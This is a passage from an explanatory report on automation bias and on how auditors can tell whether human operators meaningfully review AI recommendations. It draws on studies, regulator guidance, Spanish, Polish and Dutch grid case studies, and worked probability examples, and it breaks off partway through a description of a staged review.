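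Workload can make people rely on AI advice either more or less. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments on time pressure, both with lay participants. When people saw the AI's prediction at the start, those with less time were less likely to adjust their answer enough when the prediction was wrong. When people answered first and saw the advice later, those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer. Hurried people seem to stay with whatever came first, so a busy operator may over-rely on advice that arrives early and ignore advice that arrives late.

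Experts have better grounds for disagreeing with a system, which helps when the system is wrong but can hurt when it is right. The experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than their juniors, while the cardiologists held on to their own mistakes. Juniors may also find it harder to reject a system's advice. A surgical trainee in the trauma experiment said they might be afraid to go against the AI, assuming its developers had trained it on the best standard of care.

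Higher stakes have a less certain effect. They make checking more worthwhile, but they can also make operators more afraid to depart from the advice. Some of the trauma providers worried that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences or make their colleagues distrust them. Mosier and colleagues' pilots did not perform significantly better when the researchers held them accountable, which suggests that more pressure does not reliably make operators more careful.

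### What the remedies achieve

Researchers have tested several remedies, some of which organisations commonly rely on. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested whether a more transparent display helped people reject bad advice from Caskade, a system that recommended one of two manoeuvres. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* added reliability signals to ChatGPT's diagnoses. In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and tested training focused on automation bias.

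| Remedy | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent display** | How often people followed Caskade's wrong advice | 60.6% with it, 51.3% without; not a significant difference |
| **Reliability signals** | Physicians' diagnostic reasoning score | 7.6 percentage points higher with the signals |
| **Judging first** | Accuracy when the heart-sound AI was always wrong | 52% when judging first, 65% when seeing the AI first |
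| **Training on automation bias** | Errors in the flight experiment | Fewer commission errors, but no reduction in omission errors |
| **A second crew member** | Errors in the flight experiment | Crews and individuals equally likely to make either kind |

Explanations can increase over-reliance because even a wrong recommendation may come with a plausible reason. Mastrianni and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies and increased it in others. Explanations probably help most when they make the advice easier to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect an area that the software has outlined on a scan, but a general list of the factors in a risk score gives a caseworker little to verify. Caskade's users had some ability to spot errors, since they followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones.

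The reliability signals produced the most encouraging result in the table. In that trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and we can't tell from the trial which signals produced it.

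The traffic light worked as a second opinion from other models. Planted errors are an easy test of it because the other models had not made those mistakes and so had a good chance of spotting them. If several models shared a real misconception, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust the diagnosis more than with no light. A hospital that wants to use such signals needs to test them on errors its own system has made.

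Having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks even where it reduces over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues report that in earlier studies it made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, so it may replace some incorrect acceptances with incorrect overrides. Users also found systems that made them judge first less useful. The approach may still be worthwhile because, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, practising independent assessment could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

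Training seems to help operators question what the system displays more than it helps them notice what the system misses. A trained pilot can question a displayed recommendation, but when the system misses a fault, nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The training may have helped anyway, since untrained physicians might have done even worse, but a training certificate is poor evidence that an operator could catch the system's errors.

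Adding a second person is no safeguard if both assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert. This matters for the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, although the rule requires them to confirm it separately, whereas the crews worked together.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving hospitals and AI developers more responsibility for detecting malfunctions, since they can monitor results across many patients. Suppose an AI normally marks 30% of heart recordings as abnormal and the figure rises to 45% within a week. A physician who sees ten patients would have trouble noticing the change, because she often sees three or four abnormal results in ten. A hospital with 2,000 recordings that week would see 900 abnormal results instead of the expected 600 or so, which is a strong reason to investigate.

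### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments show that wrong advice can cause errors that trained people would otherwise avoid. Researchers assigned people to conditions at random or compared the same people's performance with and without good advice, so differences in skill between operators are unlikely to explain the errors. But the effect may be much larger or smaller at work than in a laboratory.

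Researchers include far more errors than would be acceptable in most workplaces so that they can collect enough data in an hour or two. In several of these studies, between a quarter and a half of the recommendations were wrong, and the heart-sound AI ended up wrong every time. An operator whose system fails once in 500 cases has less reason to expect an error and may be worse at catching it, but she also has months to learn how her system behaves, which the participants did not.

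Laboratory tasks also leave out much of the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model support for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose bad advice. She may also be tired and have several other patients waiting. These differences could make her either less or more likely to follow bad advice than people in an experiment, so nobody can apply a percentage from an experiment to a hospital or control room.

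Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians corrected the rest of the errors, a better record than the radiologists had with the wrong mammogram suggestions. But doctors learn to read heart traces themselves and can take another within minutes, while caseworkers have no comparable way to check a risk score, so the result is weak evidence about caseworkers.

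## How can an auditor tell a considered decision from a habitual approval?

An operator who studies a recommendation and agrees with it produces the same log entry as one who clicks "accept" without reading it. Experiments on automation bias can't establish which happened in a particular office, so the auditor needs evidence from the workplace. The deployer may already log some of it, such as how long each decision took and how often operators override recommendations. The rest requires a test, such as planting a wrong recommendation to see who catches it.

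### Time spent and data opened

Review time is most useful as a lower limit, below which a person could not have considered the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That person would need to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute. Nobody can do that, so an auditor could conclude from the workload alone that most of the approvals were not based on reading the reports.

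Performance targets can explain why people work so fast. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) attributes this partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

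A long decision time proves much less than a short one, since the operator may have left the case open while she answered the telephone. Averages can hide both rushed approvals and idle time. If a caseworker approves nine cases in 20 seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 27 minutes, her average is three minutes, which looks reasonable.

Judging decisions by their speed can also be unfair to experts. A benefits official with 15 years' experience may correctly assess a routine claim in 30 seconds, while a trainee needs four minutes. The Dutch data protection authority, in the consultation version of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), accepts that no single length of time is right for every decision. It suggests running through the process several times with the people who do the work, if necessary with artificial data, to estimate how long they usually take.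 An auditor can also compare each operator's times on different cases. An expert who spends 30 seconds on a routine claim and six minutes on a complicated one is adjusting to the case, but one who spends 30 seconds on both probably isn't.

Access logs also show which files the official opened. If a decision depended on a medical letter that she never opened, she can't have considered the letter unless she read it elsewhere. A record that she opened it is weaker evidence, because staff who know that managers count clicks can open every file and close it without reading it.

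An operator's use of information the system didn't have is better evidence. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A note about the appointment would be hard to write without looking into the case. The same applies when the reviewer accepts the system's recommendation, which the Dutch draft also expects staff to be able to justify. "Late on six days, no leave booked on any of them" is much better evidence of checking than "agree with system".

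### What an override rate can show

An auditor can easily calculate the share of recommendations that operators override, which gives an upper limit on how many errors they caught. Suppose operators should override 5% of a system's 1,000 recommendations, or 50, but override only 0.5%, or five. Even if all five overrides are right, the operators have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

The auditor can't infer the 5% error rate from the override rate and has to estimate it separately, for example by asking experts to re-examine a random sample of cases. If the experts find that only 0.5% of the recommendations were wrong, five overrides are what perfect checking would produce. A low override rate may therefore mean that the system is very good, that the operators aren't checking it, or that they notice errors but feel unable to object.

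A higher override rate is not necessarily better. Operators who overrode 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would reach the expected 5%, but on average they would catch only two or three of the wrong recommendations and reject more than 47 good ones.

For the same reason, staff could easily game a target for overrides by rejecting borderline cases that hardly matter or making trivial changes, such as raising a forecast from 10,000 MW to 10,010 MW. Former naviHealth employees described pressure to agree with an algorithm. Pressure to disagree would distort decisions too. The Dutch draft treats the rate more cautiously, as a starting point for further investigation.

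### Police in Spain and job centres in Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers enter answers to standard questions, and the software produces a risk score that helps determine what protection she gets. For women with higher scores, this may include regular patrols near their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser. According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), officers accepted the scores about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it.

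The figure is probably older than it appears. EDPS presents it as the finding of an external audit, but that audit, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022), took it from a 2014 study. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a study from that year. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether they had measured it again. The system has changed since 2014, so a rate from that year is poor evidence of how officers use it now. Spain introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019 and in January 2025 announced VioGén 2, which can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information.

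Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, infers from the 95% that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and hand their judgement over to the system. This may be true, but the rate doesn't establish it. In the version Eticas examined, officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the 95% may include cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but couldn't change it. Officers also supply the answers from which the software calculates the score, so an officer who is worried about a woman can affect the score before there is anything to override.

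Figures on later violence don't show whether officers considered a score or approved it out of habit. The Star reports that about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, have reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the victims had one of these two ratings. But some women correctly rated at low risk will still be harmed, so an auditor can't assume that officers should have raised 14% of the low scores. The auditor would have to check the individual files for signs of danger that the score did not reflect.

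In Poland, fear seems to explain at least part of the low override rate. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category but rarely did. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned staff not to correct the profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. EDPS adds that advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

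An adviser in one of these offices could have read every file carefully and still approved every category. Her decision times and access logs would have looked good, but an auditor would have learned more by interviewing her in confidence. The case also illustrates the Dutch authority's warning that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm. Staff are more likely to feel watched for disagreeing if the deployer examines only their overrides, as the Polish handbook implied, than if it also examines acceptances.

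### Changes in the rate

A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level if little else has changed. Suppose operators override 40 of 1,000 recommendations in January and 10 of 1,000 in June. If the provider released a better model in March, the rate may have fallen because fewer recommendations were wrong. But if the model and the mix of cases stayed the same, and experts still find that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the operators are probably checking less. In an office with only 100 recommendations a month, the same rates would mean four overrides in January and one in June, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

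The override rate can also stay flat when it should rise. In the heart-sound experiment, few physicians noticed that the AI was getting worse, even when it was always wrong. An auditor who knows that a system's accuracy fell in a certain month can check whether overrides increased afterwards. If they didn't, the operators either missed the change or failed to act on it.

Workload is another possible cause. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that Spanish police relied more on VioGén's scores as the pandemic added to their work. The busier officers may have checked the scores less, but the pandemic may also have changed the kinds of cases they saw. An auditor could investigate by comparing similar cases from busy and quiet weeks in the same office, all scored by the same version of the software.

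### Second opinions and unaided decisions

An auditor can also give the same cases to another reviewer. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which each person judges the case without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review provides better evidence because a reviewer who sees an earlier approval may simply repeat it.

Even then, high agreement can mean very little. Two reviewers who accept everything will always agree, which is no evidence that either of them is checking. If they each override 5% of cases at random, they will both accept 90.25% of cases and both override 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time without reading anything. The auditor learns more from whether they override the same cases. If each reviewer overrides 50 of the same 1,000 cases, chance alone would lead them to choose the same case two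 or three times. If they choose the same case 35 times, they are almost certainly responding to something in the files, though they may share a misconception about what it means.

The deployer can find out how much the advice influences an operator by withholding it. The Dutch draft suggests having staff make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing the two. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with the system in 12% of cases when she decides without seeing its advice, but overrides it in only 0.5% of similar cases when she can see it. The advice is probably changing her decision in most of the cases where they would have differed. That may be good if the system is usually right, so an expert has to examine some of the disagreements before anyone calls it over-reliance.

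Unaided decisions also reveal whether an operator can still do the work by herself. If she can't, her approvals probably involve little independent checking. Withholding useful advice in live cases could harm the people they concern, so a deployer can use closed cases instead, although an operator who knows it is an exercise may be more careful than usual.

### Seeded errors

A **seeded error** is a recommendation that the tester knows to be wrong and places among real ones to see whether operators catch it. The tester knows how many errors there were to find, which removes the main weakness of the override rate. X-ray security screening already uses software called Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they caught each one. The Dutch draft proposes a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which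 an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff detect them.

A perfect score on a short test is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an operator catches all of 30 seeded errors. If she normally missed 5% of such errors, she would still have a 21% chance of catching all 30 (0.95^30), so the result hardly counts against that possibility. To find the 95% upper bound, the auditor calculates the miss rate *m* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

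(1 − *m*)^30 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The operator could therefore still be missing almost one error in ten. If she misses just one of the 30, the upper bound rises to about 15%. She would have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row to show with the same confidence that she misses no more than 1%.

Few workplaces could run that many tests. If a deployer plants an error in one of every 200 recommendations and an operator handles 20 a day, she will need 300 working days to see 30 planted errors. Ten operators could see 30 between them in 30 days, but the result would be a team average. Each operator would have seen only three, and someone who normally misses half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

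The calculation also applies only to errors like those in the test. The Dutch draft mentions an algorithm that might treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when the cause is a misplaced comma, which a person would quickly recognise. An official who caught 30 errors of that kind could still miss the error in a believable risk score calculated from last year's income. The test is more useful if the seeded errors resemble mistakes the system has made.

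Seeding errors into live work can be dangerous. A tester who lowered a real woman's VioGén score to see whether an officer noticed would leave her with less protection if the officer missed the change. Testers therefore need to use invented or closed cases, or software that stops the false recommendation before anyone acts on it. Seeded cases also take up time that operators could spend on real ones. Operators who know about the tests may reject a surprising but correct recommendation because they think it is a test.

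Frequent seeded errors, like the frequent errors in laboratory experiments, may also make operators more alert than usual. This may be a benefit in itself, but the auditor can't assume that operators were equally alert before the testing began.

Even a small test can help explain a low override rate. If operators override 0.5% of real recommendations but catch 28 of 30 realistic seeded errors, the system is probably making few mistakes of that kind. If they catch only six, they are either not checking or not willing to object, and the auditor can ask them about the errors they let through.

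### What the data protection authorities recommend

*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, May 2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions that includes most of these measures. It covers whether the institution records and analyses every override, and whether it has indicators for oversight, such as the frequency of overrides and the rate at which people detect errors. It also covers regular internal audits of the decision logs and independent audits of the whole system, including the operators' role.

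For log audits, the checklist calls for a defined sampling rate, such as 10%, and a sample that includes different outcomes, such as positive and negative decisions. Otherwise an auditor might check only refused benefits and miss those that officials wrongly granted. The auditor also needs both acceptances and overrides of the system's advice, since either can lead to a positive or negative decision.

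The number of cases sampled matters more than the percentage. In an office that makes 200 decisions a year, a 10% sample contains 20. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the sample would have about a one in three chance of including none of them. At the same rate, a national agency with a million decisions would have to review 100,000, far more than it needs for a good overall estimate. EDPS recommended in 2025 that organisations sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also pointed out that sampling happens after the decision, so a harmful mistake may be found too late to prevent it.

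The checklist supports regularly testing operators with seeded anomalies, but only when the tests would not impair operators' performance or affect individuals. Restricting tests this way addresses the main risk of live testing, though the institution must still judge when a test is safe. The institution should measure how accurately and quickly operators respond.

The EDPS checklist is meant to help institutions find gaps. It is not a formal test of legal compliance, and it does not determine when the law requires human oversight. In the introduction, the EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and cannot make up for a badly designed system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the institution should deal with the risks before putting it into use. A high override rate can therefore be a sign that the system is unfit for use, even if every override is right.

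An institution can also tick the checklist's box for seeded anomalies by running the tests and measuring the responses, even if its operators miss every anomaly. An auditor should ask for the test results as well as the completed checklist.

The Dutch and Spanish authorities mainly consider whether a person's involvement is substantial enough to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The table compares their advice with the checklist. The Dutch column follows the March 2025 consultation version.

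| Evidence | EDPS checklist | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | AEPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | Record and analyse all overrides; use their frequency as an indicator | Track rejections as a starting point for investigation | No measure, but ask whether the organisation limits or penalises challenges |
| **Seeded errors** | Introduce them regularly, if this harms neither performance nor individuals | Carry out recurring "mystery shopping" | Not included |
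| **Decisions without the system** | Test operators periodically | Give staff such decisions regularly | Not included |
| **Time** | Measure average reaction time; set a maximum workload for each shift | Allow enough time for the type of decision | Allow enough time for each decision |
| **Second reviewer** | Have more than one person independently oversee high-impact decisions | Consider sharing decisions within a team | Use more than one supervisor in some cases |

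The Dutch authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, still calls for monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), acknowledges that the guidance does not settle when an algorithm's result counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. An organisation could therefore follow the advice on human intervention and still be unsure whether Article 22 applies.

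The Spanish guidance is to check whether a person had the authority to change the outcome, the training to evaluate it, the independence to challenge it, and the time and information to do so. These checks can show that a considered decision was impossible, as with the official who has 10,000 pages to read in a day, but not that one took place, because an official who has all of these may still approve cases out of habit. To address this, the guidance calls for continuous review and assurances that people are diligent, but it doesn't explain how to test for diligence. The Dutch and EDPS measures are more useful for that.

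None of the three documents sets a pass mark for operators. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS called for standard metrics to assess how well human oversight works. Without them, the auditor and deployer should agree before a test how many seeded errors operators may miss. If they wait for the results, the deployer can call catching 24 of 30 errors a success, while a critic can object that operators missed one in five.

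## When is it reasonable to override the system?

An override is reasonable if it was defensible given what the operator knew or should have known, the time she had, and how serious each possible error would be. Auditors need this standard because a tester who plants an error knows the right answer in advance, but nobody does when an operator rejects a real recommendation. Two competent dispatchers can disagree about a close case and both act reasonably.

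A dispatcher should have known about any entry in a shift log that every dispatcher has to read. An audit of her decision to override the system weighs the possible harm to the public and the grid, not the blame she expects if the override fails.

### A warning that is usually false

In a hypothetical case, a tool warns a dispatcher that a power line is about to overload and recommends redispatch, which means paying one power plant to produce less and another to produce more so that less power flows through the line. In past records, the line overloaded in 5% of similar situations. The tool warns of 90% of overloads and gives a false alarm in 10% of the situations without one.

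Out of 10,000 such situations, 500 lead to an overload, and the tool warns of 450 of them. It also gives 950 false alarms in the other 9,500. So 450 of its 1,400 warnings are true, a **positive predictive value** of 32%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(overload | warning) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

Suppose redispatch costs 1 unit, whether or not it was needed, and prevents a loss of 20 units if the line would have overloaded. If the risk of an overload is *p*, overriding the warning costs 20*p* on average, so redispatch is cheaper when the risk is above 5%. At a risk of 32%, overriding costs 6.4 units on average, so the dispatcher should accept the recommendation even though about two in three warnings are false.

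Now suppose the shift log contains a report of a faulty sensor on the line, which the tool doesn't take into account. In past cases, this fault was present during 2% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. The fault is therefore a tenth as common with true warnings as with false ones, which gives it a **likelihood ratio** of 0.1. Of the 1,400 warnings, 199 would come with the fault, and only nine of those would be true. The risk falls to 4.5% and the average cost of an override to 0.9 units, so the override is reasonable, even though about one in 22 such overrides will end in an overload.

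A fault that is weaker evidence of a false warning would not justify an override. If it were present during 4% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, the ratio would be 0.2 and the risk 8.7%. The average loss from an override would be about 1.7 units, so the dispatcher should redispatch.

Before the warning, the odds of an overload are 1 to 19. The warning multiplies them by nine, because it is nine times as likely when an overload is coming as when one is not (90% against 10%). Redispatch is worthwhile when the odds are above 1 to 19, which happens to equal the starting odds in this example. Overriding the warning is therefore reasonable only if the dispatcher's own evidence is strong enough to cancel it, with a likelihood ratio below one ninth, or about 0.11.

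The example so far assumes that the dispatcher must decide at once. If she could call the substation to find out whether the line was going to overload, she could redispatch only when necessary. At a risk of 4.5%, this would cost about 0.05 units on average plus the cost of the call, far less than either overriding or redispatching immediately. Her override is therefore hard to defend if she had half an hour and didn't call, but reasonable if she had only two minutes and the call takes ten.

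### Reasons that justify an override

To justify an override, the dispatcher needs information the system lacked, knowledge of a defect that affects this recommendation, or a legitimate aim that the system doesn't account for. A general impression that the system gives too many false alarms isn't enough, because the 32% already reflects them.

Grid operators often have newer information than their software. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Their forecasts ran only every one to three hours and soon went out of date, so the operators compared them with live measurements, weather reports and electricity prices. In one case, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit although the forecast showed no congestion. The operator monitored the load and prepared a backup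 plan, then decided to act when it reached 120%. An operator would have had good reason to reject any advice based on that forecast.

Defects can also come from simplifications in the software. Many planning tools use the DC approximation, a fast but simplified calculation of how power flows through a grid. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether lines would overload after any single element fails, a standard called N-1 security. The paper cautions that passing this check does not show that a plan keeps voltages safe or the grid stable. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, investigated tools that plan changes to the grid's layout and found that none yet handled overloads, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale.

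An operator has a strong reason to reject a proposed plan if she knows it would push the voltage too low at a certain substation. If she says only that the tool ignores voltage, she still has to explain why that matters for this plan, because the tool ignores voltage in every plan it proposes.

An operator may also have aims that the tool ignores or gives too little weight. Groeneveld and colleagues note that switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure. Koster adds that it can endanger maintenance staff working nearby. A dispatcher has a legitimate aim if she rejects a plan because a crew is at the substation, but not if she rejects redispatch because she dislikes negotiating with power producers.

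### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

TenneT's operators can use GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a high-voltage grid. It proposes ways to reconnect power lines inside substations to reduce the flow through a congested line, which can avoid the cost of redispatch. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations.

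Operators check the next day's grid for congestion the evening before. The software uses the DC approximation to estimate the flows under each permitted layout for every hour. It keeps layouts that stay within safe limits for long periods and combines them into plans for the whole day, giving different weights to aims such as lower line loading and less switching. It then selects 20 to 30 varied plans and recalculates their flows with the more detailed model TenneT uses in operations. A table shows the results, with hours above a warning threshold in yellow or red.

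Running all these steps every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist, to be updated about once a month after discussion with the operators. The software recalculated the flows for these plans every day. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. However, they are describing their own tool and left a detailed analysis for a separate article.

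GridOptions leaves the final choice to the operator, who may have information that wasn't available when the software ran. It also offers several plans, so an auditor can't simply count acceptances and overrides. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that showing operators the evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

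An auditor could instead check whether the operator passed over a plan that was better than the chosen one on every measure. Groeneveld and colleagues compare plans by four measures that TenneT uses: the highest line loading after a failure, the number of extra substation splits, the number of layout changes, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. The table shows three invented plans.

| Plan | Highest loading | Extra splits | Layout changes | Hours away from normal |
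|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 96% | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **B** | 98% | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **C** | 90% | 2 | 4 | 14 |

Plan B is worse than plan A on all four measures, so an operator who chooses B needs a reason that the table doesn't cover. The choice between A and C is a trade-off between lower loading and less switching, and either could be reasonable.

Groeneveld and colleagues also developed a method for finding every plan that no other plan beats in this way, within set limits on splits and switching. For one highly congested day, it took less than three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the flows. It found plans that a less exhaustive search had missed, with little switching and no predicted overloads. They did not compare it with GridOptions. An auditor could use such a method to find out whether a better plan existed, but couldn't fault an operator for missing a plan that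 nobody had shown her.

Nobody has published evidence that TenneT's operators would recognise a bad plan from GridOptions. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. They all completed the tasks, some with help, and their average trust score was 69.2 out of 100. But the tool never gave poor advice during the test.

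### Limits of the calculation

Small changes in the assumptions can change whether an override was reasonable. The table uses the invented overload warning again, where redispatch is worthwhile if the risk of an overload is above 5%. The tool's sensitivity is 90% in every case.

| How often such situations lead to an overload | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of the dispatcher's evidence | Risk of overload | Does an override pay? |
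|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No evidence | 32% | No |
| 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | 0.2 | 8.7% | No |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 9.1% | No |

A deployer may not know these rates well. The provider may have measured the false-alarm rate on another grid, and overloads may be twice as common on windy days. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions still needs measures of its uncertainty and reliability, so its operators have no error rate to use. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of plausible rates. If the verdict changes within that range, the dispatcher could reasonably have decided either way.

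Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose the dispatcher reads in the shift log about a sensor fault with a ratio of 0.2, then hears about the same fault from a colleague. If she counts it twice, she multiplies 0.2 by 0.2 and the risk seems to fall to 1.9%, but the risk is 8.7% because there is only one fault. The same mistake can happen with weather reports and electricity prices, because wind affects both. She would also be double counting if the tool had already discounted the faulty sensor before it issued the warning.

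Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. Many of the operators in Koster's study had worked at substations before joining the control room, and the software may lack what they learned there. Asking the right question can bring out some of this knowledge. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed grid layouts, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into constraints that software could apply.

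When an operator struggles to justify an override, an auditor can similarly ask whether her colleagues would reject the same plan. If several of them do so independently from the same information, her doubt probably had a basis, even if she couldn't explain it. General unease about the technology is weaker evidence that the override was reasonable. ERCOT observes that experts may hesitate to trust a model when they can't see how it reaches its results, but that hesitation applies equally to the model's good and bad advice.

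### Automation bias as an excuse

The same test applies when an operator accepts bad advice. Suppose the tool shows no warning, which on the original figures leaves a 0.6% risk of an overload. An engineer then calls to say that a neighbouring line has failed, which is 20 times as likely if an overload is coming as if one is not. The risk rises to about 10.5%, so the dispatcher should order redispatch. But she trusts the tool and does nothing, and the line overloads.

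Automation bias may explain her mistake. Trained people have made similar mistakes in experiments, so an auditor has less reason to call her careless. But her decision was still unreasonable, because the telephone call gave her enough information to act. If auditors treated common mistakes as reasonable, operators could meet the standard by relying on the system as uncritically as everyone else does.

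The auditor should record separately whether the decision was reasonable and who was at fault. The deployer is partly at fault if it could have foreseen the bias and acted on it, for example by reducing the dispatcher's workload. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system, the task or the organisation. If six dispatchers make the same mistake in a year, systemic oversight is probably needed, because retraining the sixth is unlikely to solve the problem.

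Sometimes the bias makes an operator's conduct look worse. Suppose the deployer had told this dispatcher that the tool often misses overloads after a neighbouring line fails, and had given her time to check. If she still didn't check, she would have ignored a specific warning about a mistake she was likely to make. The deployer's conduct also looks worse if the deployer changed nothing after its own tests showed that dispatchers rarely made this check.

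Auditors can also be biased toward the tool's recommendation. If they see it first, they may treat it as the normal answer and look for reasons why the dispatcher departed from it. If they use the same tool to reconstruct the case, its agreement with the original recommendation is not independent evidence that the recommendation was right, because both results may contain the same error.

### How the outcome affects the reviewer

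Auditors usually examine an override because something went wrong. If the dispatcher had overridden all 199 warnings that came with the sensor fault, nine of those overrides would have been followed by an overload. Those nine would be the most likely to reach an auditor, although the dispatcher would have taken the same 4.5% risk in the other 190.

Hindsight bias can make that risk look larger than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people descriptions of historical events, including a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were told which of several possible outcomes had supposedly happened thought that outcome had been more likely from the start than participants who weren't told. They also changed their view of which facts mattered. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still gave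 it a higher probability than people who really didn't know.

A shift this small could decide the overload case. If an auditor who knows the line overloaded estimates the earlier risk at 6% instead of 4.5%, the override appears to fail the test.

**Outcome bias** is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the reviewer knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to evaluate other people's decisions about medical treatment and gambles. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. When asked, they said they shouldn't consider the outcome, but they did anyway.

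In the gambles, the students also rated a choice higher when the rejected option would have turned out badly. An auditor could make the same mistake by rerunning a plan that an operator rejected. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing GridOptions' plans afterwards against real measurements, because the forecasts are usually flawed. Such tests can help improve the tool and show whether an override was correct, but the operator didn't have the measurements when she decided.

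The experiments used students and short written cases, so they can't show how strongly knowing the outcome affects professional auditors. But they do suggest that telling auditors to ignore the outcome isn't enough.

### Hiding the outcome and the recommendation

A review can show the auditor the case in stages. Someone who won't judge it prepares the file, which includes everything within the operator's reach at the time and leaves out the result. The review then has five steps:

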